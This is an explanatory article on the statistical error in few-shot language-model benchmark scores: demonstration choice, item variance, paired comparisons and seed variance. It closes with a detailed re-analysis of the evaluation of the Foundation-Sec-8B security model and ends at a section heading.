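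These are artificial tests with simple items, and Liu counts only items whose answer was missing from the demonstrations. On an even mixture of cats and dogs, a model that always answered "cat" would score 50%. Some of the smaller models scored close to chance even with balanced labels, so the result for Qwen3 8B is the most informative. Correcting with an empty item still left a gap of 40 points, so balancing the labels beforehand is safer.

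The same bias can affect answer letters, but its effect depends on how far the model's top answer leads the others. Suppose that, from the question alone, a model gives the correct answer, C, a weight of 0.4 and the other three letters 0.2 each. If several demonstrations in a row have the answer B and this triples B's weight, B rises to 0.6 and the model gets the item wrong. If C had started at 0.94 and the others at 0.02 each, B would rise only to 0.06 and the model would still answer C. Unbalanced letters mostly change answers on items where the lead is small, which helps explain why stronger models vary less. The bias also helps on some of these items when B is correct, but if correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, that is only a quarter of them.

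Cloze prompts avoid the problem with letters, because "Lima" in a demonstration isn't one of the options for a question about Kenya's capital. A model can still repeat answers from the demonstrations when all the questions are of one kind. On LAMA, half of the smaller GPT-3's answers repeated one of the four demonstration answers, though a repeat was correct for only a quarter of the questions.

Five demonstrations can't balance four answer letters exactly. The geography prompt shown earlier has the answers B, D, A, C and B, so B appears twice and also comes last. Eight demonstrations would allow two of each letter, but one letter would still be nearest to the test item. Evaluators can vary which letter that is by shuffling the order between trials or items. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), which tests models that read images as well as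 text, uses ten sets of demonstrations for each task, balances the labels in each set wherever possible, and reports the mean and standard deviation over the ten. The balancing ensures that a gain from adding demonstrations doesn't come only from a change in how often the model gives each label.

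## What averaging over trials removes and what it leaves

Because the choice of demonstrations affects the score, many evaluators run a benchmark several times with different draws and report the average. This estimates the model's expected accuracy, its average over all the sets of demonstrations the pool could supply. More trials bring the estimate closer to that number, but some parts of the error shrink slowly and others don't shrink at all.

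The target also depends on what the items stand for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider range of similar questions). A developer who only cares about one fixed list of questions needs benchmark accuracy, but anyone who reads a score as a measure of how much geography a model knows is relying on generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the benchmark's makers could have written other questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

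### The variance of an average score

Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model gets item i right in trial j, and 0 if it doesn't. Every item in a trial has the same demonstrations. The score then splits into four parts:

Yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ

Here μ is the expected accuracy over items and demonstrations, aᵢ is how much easier item i is than the average item, and bⱼ is how much the demonstrations in trial j raise or lower accuracy on all items. The term cᵢⱼ is whatever remains, such as the effect of a demonstration about Kenya that helps with one question about Nairobi. The terms aᵢ, bⱼ and cᵢⱼ average to zero and have variances A, B and C.

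Averaging m independent quantities with the same variance divides that variance by m. A test with n items and J trials contains n values of a, J values of b and nJ values of c, so

Var(average score) = A/n + B/J + C/(nJ).

The standard error is the square root of this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a longer formula of the same form, with extra terms for temperature and for models that grade answers. This longer formula comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests marked by several human raters.

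One example has n = 500, A = 0.09, B = 0.0025 and C = 0.04. When scores are 0 or 1, the three variances sum to μ(1 − μ), so these values fit a model with an expected accuracy of about 84%. The square root of B is 0.05, so a typical set of demonstrations moves accuracy by about five points. The table gives the variances in squared percentage points.

| Trials | Items: A/n | Prompts: B/J | Rest: C/(nJ) | Total | Standard error (points) |
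|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 25 | 0.8 | 27.6 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.008 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Going from one trial to ten lowers the standard error by 3.2 points, but the next ninety trials lower it by only 0.7. Even an unlimited number of trials would leave a standard error of 1.3 points, which comes from the items.

An evaluator who runs one trial and uses the textbook formula √(score × (1 − score)/n) would report a standard error of about 1.6 points instead of 5.3. The formula treats the 500 answers as independent, but they all depend on the same five demonstrations. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the smaller figure would contain the expected accuracy only about 45% of the time. With MMLU's 14,042 items and the same variances, the share would fall to about 10%, because more items narrow the interval around the accuracy for one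 particular prompt.

Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. With one grading model and one prompt, the usual 95% intervals contained the right value only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) likewise shows that, on benchmarks that use language models as graders, adding items does not reduce errors that come from the choice of grader.

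A spread of five points is large for a newer base model, though. For several such models, Li and colleagues found a standard deviation of about one point across sets of demonstrations on 500 MMLU items. The variance across trials on fixed items is B + C/n, so if C is again 0.04, C/n accounts for 0.8 of the 1.0 squared points and B for only 0.2. With A also unchanged, ten trials would take ten times the work and lower the standard error on 500 items only from 1.7 to 1.4 points. On all 14,042 items, they would lower it from 0.5 to 0.3. The choice of demonstrations is the largest source of error on the full test, even though its effect is small, because averaging over so many items nearly removes the other two sources.

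### The floor set by the items

More trials can't reduce A/n, because every trial uses the same items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same limit for models that sample their answers at random. The paper treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger population and divides the variance of a score into one part from the choice of questions and another from the randomness of the answers. Answering each question K times divides only the second part by K.

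In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The choice of questions contributes 1/12 to the variance per question, and the randomness of the answers contributes 1/6. Averaging two answers per question removes a third of the total variance, averaging four removes half, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds.

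The limit can be much tighter in practice. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repetition had little randomness to remove. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The researchers sampled at a low temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably give repetition more randomness to remove.

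Two tests with the same average score can also benefit differently from repetition. NIST compared two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One has questions about small tables, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models' scores varied less between runs of the same question but more from one question to the next. In the formula, the table task therefore has a larger A and a smaller C, so it needs more questions, while repeated runs help more on the logic task.

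Repetition is most useful when a test is short and the answers are sampled at random. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, including one of 30 problems and one of 40. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs and recommend at least ten runs. The 15-point figure can't be a standard deviation on these tests, since 30 independently sampled answers can't produce one above 9.1 points. It may be the gap between the best and worst runs. Repeating the test is still good advice, but it doesn't reduce A, the variance between questions in the model's chance of answering correctly. If A is 0.09, the standard error on a 30-item test can't fall below 5.5 points, however often the evaluator runs it.

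Evaluators of base models often avoid random answers by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters or using greedy decoding. Rerunning the same prompt then gives the same score, but removing the randomness doesn't make the score more accurate. Miller shows this for true-or-false questions, using the example in which chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the model always picks its more probable answer, a question it had a 51% chance of getting right is always right, and one with a 49% chance is always wrong. The variance from the answers falls from 1/6 to zero, but the variance from the questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one run is still 1/4, and repeating the run can no longer reduce it.

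Miller therefore suggests using the probability of the correct answer as the score where possible. This score removes the randomness without this rounding, but it changes what the test measures.

The floor is higher than A/n when items come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands one passage may get all the questions about it wrong, so the questions are not independent. In Miller's calculations, allowing for the groups raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points, but on RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, it raised it only from 0.46 to 0.51.

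If more items are available, adding them usually reduces error more than adding trials. Messing measured this on 200 MMLU questions with three models and four wordings of the instructions. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average score, and all the terms involving the wording made up 2.7%. With a fixed number of model calls, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as first adding questions and then, when those ran out, adding new wordings.

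These percentages apply to a 200-question test. On the full benchmark, the questions' contribution would be about seventy times smaller, and wording would matter relatively more. The result also depends on which wordings count as acceptable. Messing left out a fifth prompt that didn't ask for a letter, because many of the answers to it were cut off. Including it and marking those answers wrong would have raised the wording's share from 2.7% to 70%.

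Averaging can't correct an error that affects every trial in the same way, either. If the answer key is wrong for 3% of the items, it is wrong for those items in every trial. A badly placed space in the template or a length correction that favours short answers also affects every trial. Such errors don't appear in the formula, because they change μ.

### What fresh demonstrations gain and cost

With one shared prompt per trial, bⱼ is the same for all n items. If the evaluator instead draws new demonstrations for every item, each answer has its own b, and a run of J trials contains nJ of them. The variance becomes

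Var(average score) = A/n + (B + C)/(nJ).

In the worked example, a single trial that draws new examples for each question has a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 5.3 for a single trial with a shared prompt and 2.1 for the average of ten such trials. Drawing new examples for each question also makes the textbook formula for the standard error correct, because the answers no longer share a prompt. HELM deliberately uses a shared prompt in each trial to show how much the score depends on the set of examples.

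Drawing new demonstrations for each item takes more computing than using the same ones throughout, because software for running language models, such as *SGLang* (2023), can reuse computation only for the opening text that prompts share. If each demonstration and each test question is 80 tokens long, the software processes five shared demonstrations once, for 400 tokens, and then 80 tokens for each item, or 40,400 tokens for 500 items. New demonstrations raise the total to 240,000, because the software must process all 480 tokens for each item.

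One trial with fresh draws thus takes about as much computing as six with shared prompts. In the example, six shared trials would have a standard error of 2.5 points, so the fresh draws are the better use of the computing. But if B is as small as it seems to be for newer models on MMLU, the six shared trials have the lower standard error, 1.4 points against 1.6, because they also average out some of C. With these numbers, the two methods have equal standard errors when the square root of B is about two points.

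An evaluator can get most of the benefit with much less compute by drawing a moderate number of sets and using each for a different group of items. With g sets in one run, the variance is A/n + B/g + C/n.

| Design | Tokens processed | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One trial, one shared set | 40,400 | 5.3 |
| One trial, 10 sets for 50 items each | 44,000 | 2.3 |
| One trial, 50 sets for 10 items each | 60,000 | 1.8 |
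| One trial, a fresh set for each item | 240,000 | 1.6 |
| Ten trials, one shared set in each | 404,000 | 2.1 |
| Ten trials, a fresh set for each item | 2,400,000 | 1.4 |

Using fifty example sets in one run gives a smaller error than ten full trials and takes about a seventh of the compute. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* reached a similar conclusion when it paired items and sets at random. The evaluator should assign items to groups at random, because otherwise the items on a difficult subject might be paired with an unhelpful set.

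*Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) combines the methods in another way, using a large fixed block of random examples and a few examples similar to the current item. Most of the prompt remains reusable, but much of the prompt error would also remain because all items share the fixed block.

Older advice about how many example sets to draw assumed that each new set took much more computing. In *FLEX*, Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) simulated tests in which a model was fine-tuned on each new set. They found 95% confidence intervals became reliable only with more than 60 sets, and chose 90 sets with about 470 test items each. Each new set took more than a minute and a half of computing, compared with less than a second for each test item. For a base model that only reads its demonstrations, a new set takes a few hundred tokens, so evaluators have much less reason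 to stop at three or five sets.

### Standard deviation and standard error

Reports often give an average over trials followed by "±" and a number, which can mean several things. In the example with ten shared-prompt trials, all of these would be correct answers to different questions:

- The standard deviation across trials is √(B + C/n), or 5.1 points. It shows how far a single trial typically falls from the average on these items, and it doesn't shrink as the number of trials grows.
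- The standard error from the choice of demonstrations is the standard deviation divided by √10, or 1.6 points. It shows how far the ten-trial average probably is from the average over all possible draws, with the same 500 items.
- The standard error for new items as well as new demonstrations is 2.1 points.

Someone who has only five solved examples and wants to know what to expect needs the first figure. The second is right for benchmark accuracy and the third for generalized accuracy. Before using a "±", a reader has to know which of the three it refers to, including in the error figures that Foundation-Sec-8B's developers give for their ten trials.

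The scores of the ten trials aren't enough to calculate the third figure. Suppose the 500 items happen to be easy, and the model's expected accuracy on them is two points higher than on similar questions in general. All ten scores are then about two points too high, and so is their average. The differences between the scores stay the same, so neither the standard deviation nor the standard error calculated from them reflects this error. In the example, the standard error calculated from the scores of a hundred trials would be 0.5 points, but the error for new items is 1.4 points.

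Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this missing part data noise and distinguishes it from prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question. Prediction noise usually comes from random sampling, but the paper also counts choices such as prompt formatting. It criticises benchmarks that calculate their error bars only from repeated runs. Messing shows the effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents. The published intervals covered only reruns of the same 89 tasks and separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Intervals that also allowed for other tasks, and for the software around the model, overlapped for all 16 pairs.

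The evaluator can estimate the item part from the individual answers by averaging each item's score over the ten trials, calculating the standard deviation of those 500 averages and dividing it by √500. In the example this gives 1.4 points. Combining it with the 1.6 points from the trials gives √(1.4² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.1 points. This counts the C/(nJ) term twice, but the term is so small that this has little effect.

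Treating all 5,000 answers as independent would give only 0.5 points. Zhou and colleagues found that this mistake, in their programming tests, produced an interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set.

An estimate based on item-level answers can understate how much a score varies between runs when the questions share a set of demonstrations. Wang recommends item-level estimates because comparing a few total scores is so imprecise. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the item-level estimate had about one five-hundredth of the variance of the estimate from total scores. But the formula assumes that the randomness affects each question separately, and Wang's appendix warns that it fails when one random choice, such as a shared set of demonstrations, affects many questions together. In the example, the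 formula gives 0.9 points, which is how much scores would vary if demonstrations were drawn afresh for each question. Trials with shared prompts vary by 5.1 points.

A standard deviation estimated from a few trials is uncertain. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) gives its relative error as about 1/√(2(J − 1)) for J trials, which is 50% for three trials and 24% for ten. Two models with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4 points over ten trials may therefore be equally sensitive to their demonstrations. For the same reason, a 95% interval from the trial scores should extend 2.26 standard errors each way for ten trials and 4.30 for three, instead of the usual 1.96.

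### Why two models should get the same prompts

Most readers want to know which of two models is better, and evaluators can measure the difference between two models' scores more precisely than either score. Wang compares the problem to exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, its difficulty can't explain the gap.

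For two models tested on the same n items, the item part of the variance of the difference is

(A₁ + A₂ − 2 × covariance)/n,

where the covariance measures how far the two models find the same items easy. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the item variance of the difference. Miller's paper gives the saving as a third, but this seems to be an arithmetic slip, since its own figures of 1/12 for each variance and 1/24 for the covariance give a half. The mistake carries over into its estimate that a test needs about 969 questions to detect a three-point difference reliably. The corrected figure is about 727.

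The same reasoning applies to demonstrations. Suppose two models have the variances in the example, and each is evaluated in ten trials on 500 items. With separate items and demonstrations, the standard error of the difference is 3.0 points. If the models share the items, and item difficulties have a correlation of 0.7 between the models, it falls to 2.5. If they also share the ten sets of demonstrations, and the effects of those sets have the same correlation, it falls to 1.7.

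The last gain is less certain, because Lu and colleagues found that an example order that suits one model may not suit another. If the sets that help one model are unrelated to those that help another, sharing sets gains nothing, but it has no downside and rules out the possibility that one model got better examples. Bragg and colleagues also argue for giving every method the same draws and publishing the result for each draw, so that others can compare methods pair by pair.

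A single shared set may suit one of the models, so the evaluator should calculate the difference between the models in each of the ten trials. The standard deviation of those ten differences, divided by √10, gives the prompt error of the comparison, whatever the correlation is. The evaluator still has to calculate the item error from the item-level differences, as for a single score.

Pairing and averaging work best together. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. When the models are analyzed separately and give one answer per problem, their scores must differ by 11 points to be significantly different statistically. Pairing alone or averaging over many answers alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

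This seems to conflict with the finding by Zhou and colleagues that repetition narrows intervals by 23% at most. The results differ mainly because they measured single scores, which include all the variation from differences in difficulty between problems. In a paired comparison, most of those differences cancel, so the remaining noise is largely randomness that averaging can remove. Wang found across many benchmarks that prediction noise in paired comparisons was usually larger than data noise. Temperature also affects which is larger. On one programming test, data noise was larger at 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8.

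Wang's rule of thumb for readers who have only two published scores is that, with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one of the scores. For two models near 70% on MMLU, that is about 0.4 points, so a gap below roughly 0.8 points could easily be chance. The rule doesn't include the error from a shared set of demonstrations, so a somewhat larger gap may also be chance.

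### Differences between training runs

Averaging over trials can't show how much scores vary between training runs, because every trial tests the same weights. Training the model again with the same data and settings but different random starting weights would produce a slightly different model with a different score. Someone choosing between two finished models can ignore this variation, but a developer who tests one model per corpus needs to know how large it is before concluding that one corpus is better.

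Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, measured this by training ten seven-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each. The models differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. The table gives the standard deviation between the ten models, averaged over 21 points in training. The last column gives the standard error from the choice of items, which is the published 95% margin divided by 1.96.

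| Benchmark | Items | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | Item standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 16.4 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| MMLU, letters | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, cloze | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

In Madaan and colleagues' results, the standard deviation between seeds is larger than the standard error from the items on five of the 14 tests, including Natural Questions and MMLU with letters. They say that the variation between seeds is generally well below the 95% margin, but that margin is almost two standard errors. Wang compared pairs of seeds and found a similar split, with more statistically significant differences than chance would produce on Natural Questions and fewer on HellaSwag.

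Suppose a developer trains one such model on each of two corpora and compares their MMLU scores when they answer with letters. The difference in score between two seeds has a standard deviation of 0.57 × √2, or 0.8 points, so a gap of up to about 1.6 points could come from the seeds alone. In cloze form, that gap is 0.6 points. These models were still near chance when answering with letters, which probably explains much of why the gap is larger in that format. Madaan and colleagues recommend the cloze form for comparing data early in training.

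Few developers can afford to train ten copies of a model to see how much its scores vary. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) instead measured variation between the checkpoints that developers save anyway. Scores can change noticeably even between neighbouring checkpoints. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied within a range of 1.7 points. The researchers also trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with the training data in different orders. Benchmarks that varied more between the final checkpoints of one run also varied more between starting weights (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86), where an R² of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

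A developer can therefore use the final checkpoints to find out which benchmarks are unstable. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the spread between checkpoints is the same size as the spread between training runs, so the first can't simply replace the second in a calculation. The usual item error can't replace either of them. On BoolQ, for example, Heineman and colleagues found little statistical noise from the items but a lot of variation between checkpoints.

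Averaging over checkpoints, rather than prompts, can also help developers predict which training corpus will be better for a larger model. Heineman and colleagues tested how often the scores of small models trained on different corpora predicted this correctly. Averaging the scores of the final checkpoints, for both the small and the large models, raised the share of correct predictions on a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. On most individual benchmarks, the gain was less than one percentage point. Neighbouring checkpoints from the same run share its starting weights, so averaging them doesn't remove any advantage or disadvantage the run had from the start.

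## One report read closely: ten trials of Foundation-Sec-8B

Foundation AI, a research group at Cisco, released the cybersecurity base model Foundation-Sec-8B in April 2025. The group made it by continuing the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B on 5.1 billion tokens of security text. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) compares the two models on five benchmarks, using ten trials with different demonstrations. The report gives enough detail to work out what we can conclude from those trials.

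### The prompts and the trials

Two of the benchmarks come from CTIBench, which covers threat intelligence, or information about attackers and their methods. CTIBench-MCQA has 2,500 multiple-choice questions. CTIBench-RCM (root-cause mapping) has 1,000 descriptions of software vulnerabilities, and the model must give the catalogue number of the weakness underlying each one, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection. CyberMetric, with 500 questions, and the English part of SecBench, with about 600, are multiple-choice tests of general security knowledge. The researchers added MMLU to check whether the security training had damaged the model's knowledge of other subjects.

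Every base model got five demonstrations. The multiple-choice prompt opens with "The following are multiple choice questions about computer security", and each demonstration ends with a line such as "Answer: D". The printed template stops after the test question's last option, so the model has to write "Answer:" itself before it gives a letter. The software then searches the output for that word and the letter after it. Kassianik and colleagues scored written answers so they could include closed models. They found that base models almost never broke the format.

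The demonstrations for MMLU came from its development set of five questions per subject, so the trials could vary little except in the order of the demonstrations. The other four benchmarks have no development set, so the researchers drew examples from the benchmarks themselves. They don't say whether they excluded these examples from scoring. If they included them, a model that copied every answer in its prompt would gain about 0.15 points on CyberMetric and less than a quarter of a point on any of the other three. Both models would gain almost equally, so this possible leak can't explain the differences between them.

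The report also doesn't say whether all the items in a trial shared one set of demonstrations, but the scores suggest that they did. If demonstrations were drawn separately for each item, the standard deviation across trials could not exceed √(score × (1 − score)/n), where n is the number of items. For Llama 3.1 8B on root-cause mapping, that limit is 1.5 points, but the standard deviation was 2.4. For WhiteRabbitNeo-V2-8B, another security model built on Llama, it was 3.1. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but chance is unlikely to explain one twice the limit.

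### Which differences are secure

The table gives each model's mean score and standard deviation over ten trials, in percentage points. The last two columns give standard errors for the difference between the models. The first, from the trials, is √((s₁² + s₂²)/10), where s₁ and s₂ are the models' standard deviations. The second is an upper bound on the standard error from the choice of items, which assumes that the two models don't tend to get the same items wrong.

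| Benchmark | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Difference | Trial error | Item error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-MCQA | 66.2 ± 0.7 | 62.3 ± 1.2 | +3.9 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| CTIBench-RCM | 72.0 ± 1.7 | 63.0 ± 2.4 | +9.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| CyberMetric | 84.8 ± 0.9 | 84.8 ± 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| SecBench | 72.3 ± 0.9 | 73.5 ± 1.1 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| MMLU | 59.3 ± 0.4 | 61.7 ± 0.4 | −2.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

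Kassianik and colleagues reason that averaging scores over several trials cancels out the effect of random examples, which is largely right. On CyberMetric, Foundation-Sec-8B's score had a standard deviation of 0.9 points across trials, so the standard error of the ten-trial mean is 0.9/√10, or about 0.3 points.

But the error from having only 500 questions can reach 1.6 points for a single score, and the published figures also imply a minimum. If all the variation between trials came from individual answers changing at random, the variance within questions would be at most 500 × 0.009², or 0.04. The total variance of right and wrong answers is 0.848 × 0.152, or 0.13, which leaves at least 0.09 for differences between questions. The error from having only 500 questions is therefore between about 1.3 and 1.6 points, more than four times the error measured across the trials.

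Three of the differences look secure even with the largest possible item error. Combining both errors gives a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7 points for the gain on CTIBench-MCQA, 4 to 14 for the gain on root-cause mapping, and 1 to 4 for the loss on MMLU. The real intervals are probably narrower, because one model is a further-trained copy of the other and the two very likely miss many of the same items. The gain on CTIBench-MCQA is the least certain of the three, because its questions come from a limited number of frameworks and regulations, and shared sources could raise the item error as shared passages do on DROP.

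The two models have identical CyberMetric scores but may still differ in how much security knowledge they contain. With the largest item error, the interval for the difference between them extends about 4.5 points in either direction. Item-level data would narrow that interval and show whether the models fail on the same questions or whether the security training added some knowledge and removed some.

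Interpreting the SecBench result also requires item-level data, because the published averages show only a net loss of 1.2 points, or about seven questions. If the extra training changed the result on only seven questions, all from right to wrong, the loss would be hard to attribute to chance. If it changed the result on forty, with 23 or 24 getting worse and 16 or 17 getting better, chance could easily produce the same net loss.

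Kassianik and colleagues also say that Foundation-Sec-8B surpasses Llama 3.1 70B by about a point on root-cause mapping, where the larger model scored 70.9 ± 1.0. That difference has a trial error of 0.6 points and an item error that could be 2.0, so the scores support calling the two models similar. That is still a good result for a model with about a ninth as many parameters.

### The cost of sampling at temperature 0.3

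At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.5 and C 0.4. At a temperature of 0.3, it answers B about 68% of the time and C 32%. If it gives B 0.9 and C 0.05, it almost always answers B. Sampling therefore changes answers mainly where the model's top two choices have similar probabilities. Since the first choice is usually right more often than the second, sampling tends to lower the score.

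The researchers also ran three of the models at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). Each entry below gives the score at temperature 0.3, then at 0.

| Model | CTIBench-MCQA | CTIBench-RCM | CyberMetric | SecBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3, 64.1 | 63.0, 63.6 | 84.8, 84.9 | 73.5, 74.4 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 66.2, 67.6 | 72.0, 72.4 | 84.8, 85.1 | 72.3, 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.8, 68.9 | 70.9, 71.0 | 91.8, 92.4 | 83.2, 83.9 |

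All twelve scores are higher at temperature 0 than at 0.3, by an average of 0.8 points. Llama 3.1 8B gained 1.8 points on CTIBench-MCQA, over four times the standard error of its ten-trial mean, so more trials at 0.3 would not have closed that gap.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Kassianik and colleagues don't report standard deviations or the number of trials for temperature 0. If each benchmark had a single set of demonstrations, a lucky set could have raised all three models' scores together, so the twelve results would not be independent.

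The temperature barely changed the comparison between the two smaller models. Foundation-Sec-8B led by 3.9 points on CTIBench-MCQA at temperature 0.3 and by 3.5 at temperature 0. On root-cause mapping, it led by 9.0 and 8.8 points respectively. The temperature matters more when comparing one of these scores with another laboratory's. On MMLU, for example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.7 here with five demonstrations, while *Mind the Gap* compared letter probabilities and got 63.9 from the same base model with no demonstrations.

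Sampling answers also makes the standard deviations harder to interpret, because they reflect both the sampling and the choice of demonstrations. Greedy decoding with ten sets of demonstrations would have taken the same compute and isolated the effect of the demonstrations.

### Five examples for one model and none for another

Kassianik and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models no demonstrations, because these models often add phrases such as "Sure, here's the answer" instead of copying a short format. GPT-4o-mini, tested this way, had standard deviations of only 0.2 or 0.3 points, against 0.7 to 1.7 for Foundation-Sec-8B on the same four benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini's prompt had no examples to vary, so only the random sampling of its answers could change its score. The smaller deviations therefore don't show that it is less sensitive to its prompt.

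Foundation-Sec-8B beat GPT-4o-mini by 6.1 points on root-cause mapping, but the two models were given different prompts. Foundation-Sec-8B's prompt included five correct answers from the same benchmark, which may have shown which weaknesses come up often. GPT-4o-mini's prompt asked for a brief justification before the answer, which may have helped in a different way. The 6.1-point gap therefore reflects both the models and the prompts, and averaging over more trials cannot separate their effects.

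The same problem arises in judging how instruction tuning changed Foundation-Sec-8B. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested the tuned version with no demonstrations. It scored 68.5 on SecBench, 3.8 points below the base model's five-shot score. They then tested both versions with five demonstrations over ten trials and found negligible differences on SecBench, CyberMetric and CTIBench-MCQA. Much of the drop therefore probably came from the change of prompt rather than lost knowledge.

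The report leaves root-cause mapping out of this comparison because tuned models tend to write long replies on that benchmark, which makes few-shot scores hard to interpret. As a result, there is no like-for-like comparison of the base and tuned versions on the benchmark where the security training helped most.

Model labels can hide the change of method. A copy of the base model's card, Foundation AI's *Foundation-Sec-8B*, gives "Llama 3.1 8B" a score of 66.4 on root-cause mapping. The card for the tuned version, Foundation AI's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct*, gives "Llama 3.1 8B" 55.8. The first score is for the base model with five demonstrations, and the second is for the instruction-tuned model with none. A reader who missed this would think that one model had lost over ten points.

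The base model's card also differs from the April 2025 report. Both describe five demonstrations and a temperature of 0.3, but Foundation-Sec-8B's score on root-cause mapping is 75.3 on the card and 72.0 in the report. The difference is about six standard errors of the ten-trial mean. One possible explanation is that the researchers scored a different set of items, since the card mentions "900+" and the benchmark has 1,000. The lead over Llama 3.1 8B is 8.8 points on the card and 9.0 in the report, so whatever changed affected both models about equally.

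### Later tests of the same models

Later reports mostly still test base models with five demonstrations and tuned models with none. In *RedSage* (2026), a report on a rival security model, Foundation-Sec-8B averaged 76.9 over nine benchmarks with five demonstrations, and its tuned version averaged 75.4 with none. Again, either the tuning or the change of prompt could have caused the drop. The comparison among base models is fairer because all of them had five demonstrations. Among these base models, the general-purpose Qwen3 8B averaged 80.8 and RedSage's own model averaged 84.6.

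Foundation AI's next report, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives no results for base models. Yang and colleagues ran five trials of each model on the security benchmarks and required every model to put its answer on the last line. DeepHat-V1-7B, a tuned security model, scored 49.3 ± 0.4 on CTIBench-MCQA, down from 64.5 ± 0.6 in the 2025 tests. They explain that it often failed to put the answer where the software looked for it. Both standard deviations are much smaller than the 15-point drop because the formatting problem affected every trial.

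The tuned Foundation-Sec-8B's score on SecBench rose instead, from 68.5 in August 2025 to 74.4 in January 2026, at the same temperature. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct led it by 3.8 points in the first test but by only 0.5 in the second. A change in the testing method can therefore change the gap between models as well as their individual scores.

The 2026 tests also help show whether the gain on root-cause mapping came from memorised records, which repeated trials can't do. Foundation-Sec-8B's training text included public vulnerability databases, so it may have contained some of the test items. Yang and colleagues built a similar test of 3,000 items from recent records, mostly from 2025. The tuned Foundation-Sec-8B led the tuned Llama by 14.3 points on this test, compared with 17.3 on CTIBench's version. Some of the new records may predate the end of the model's training data in April 2025, and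 the tuned models differ in their later training. Still, a lead that large on newer records suggests memorisation explains at most a small part of the gain.

The meaning of "±" changes within the 2026 report as well. For the security benchmarks, it is the standard deviation over five trials. The general benchmarks use the same label, but for at least two of them the values match the item standard error. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 82.2 ± 1.1 on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K and 82.3 ± 3.0 on the 164 of HumanEval, and the textbook formula for the item standard error also gives 1.1 and 3.0. The ±0.4 for MMLU in the April 2025 report equals the item standard error too, so it may not measure variation between trials. The loss on MMLU would still hold, since it is about four times the largest item standard error of the difference.

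Foundation AI now stores more of this information with each score. *Scaling FAITH Model Evaluation Analysis with BigQuery* describes the group's testing software, whose results table has columns for the number of demonstrations, the size of the pool and the temperature. The table has no column for the random seed or the demonstrations, so anyone comparing two models on each set of demonstrations would have to look for them in the files from each run.

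## Average, best or fixed prompt: three ways to report a score

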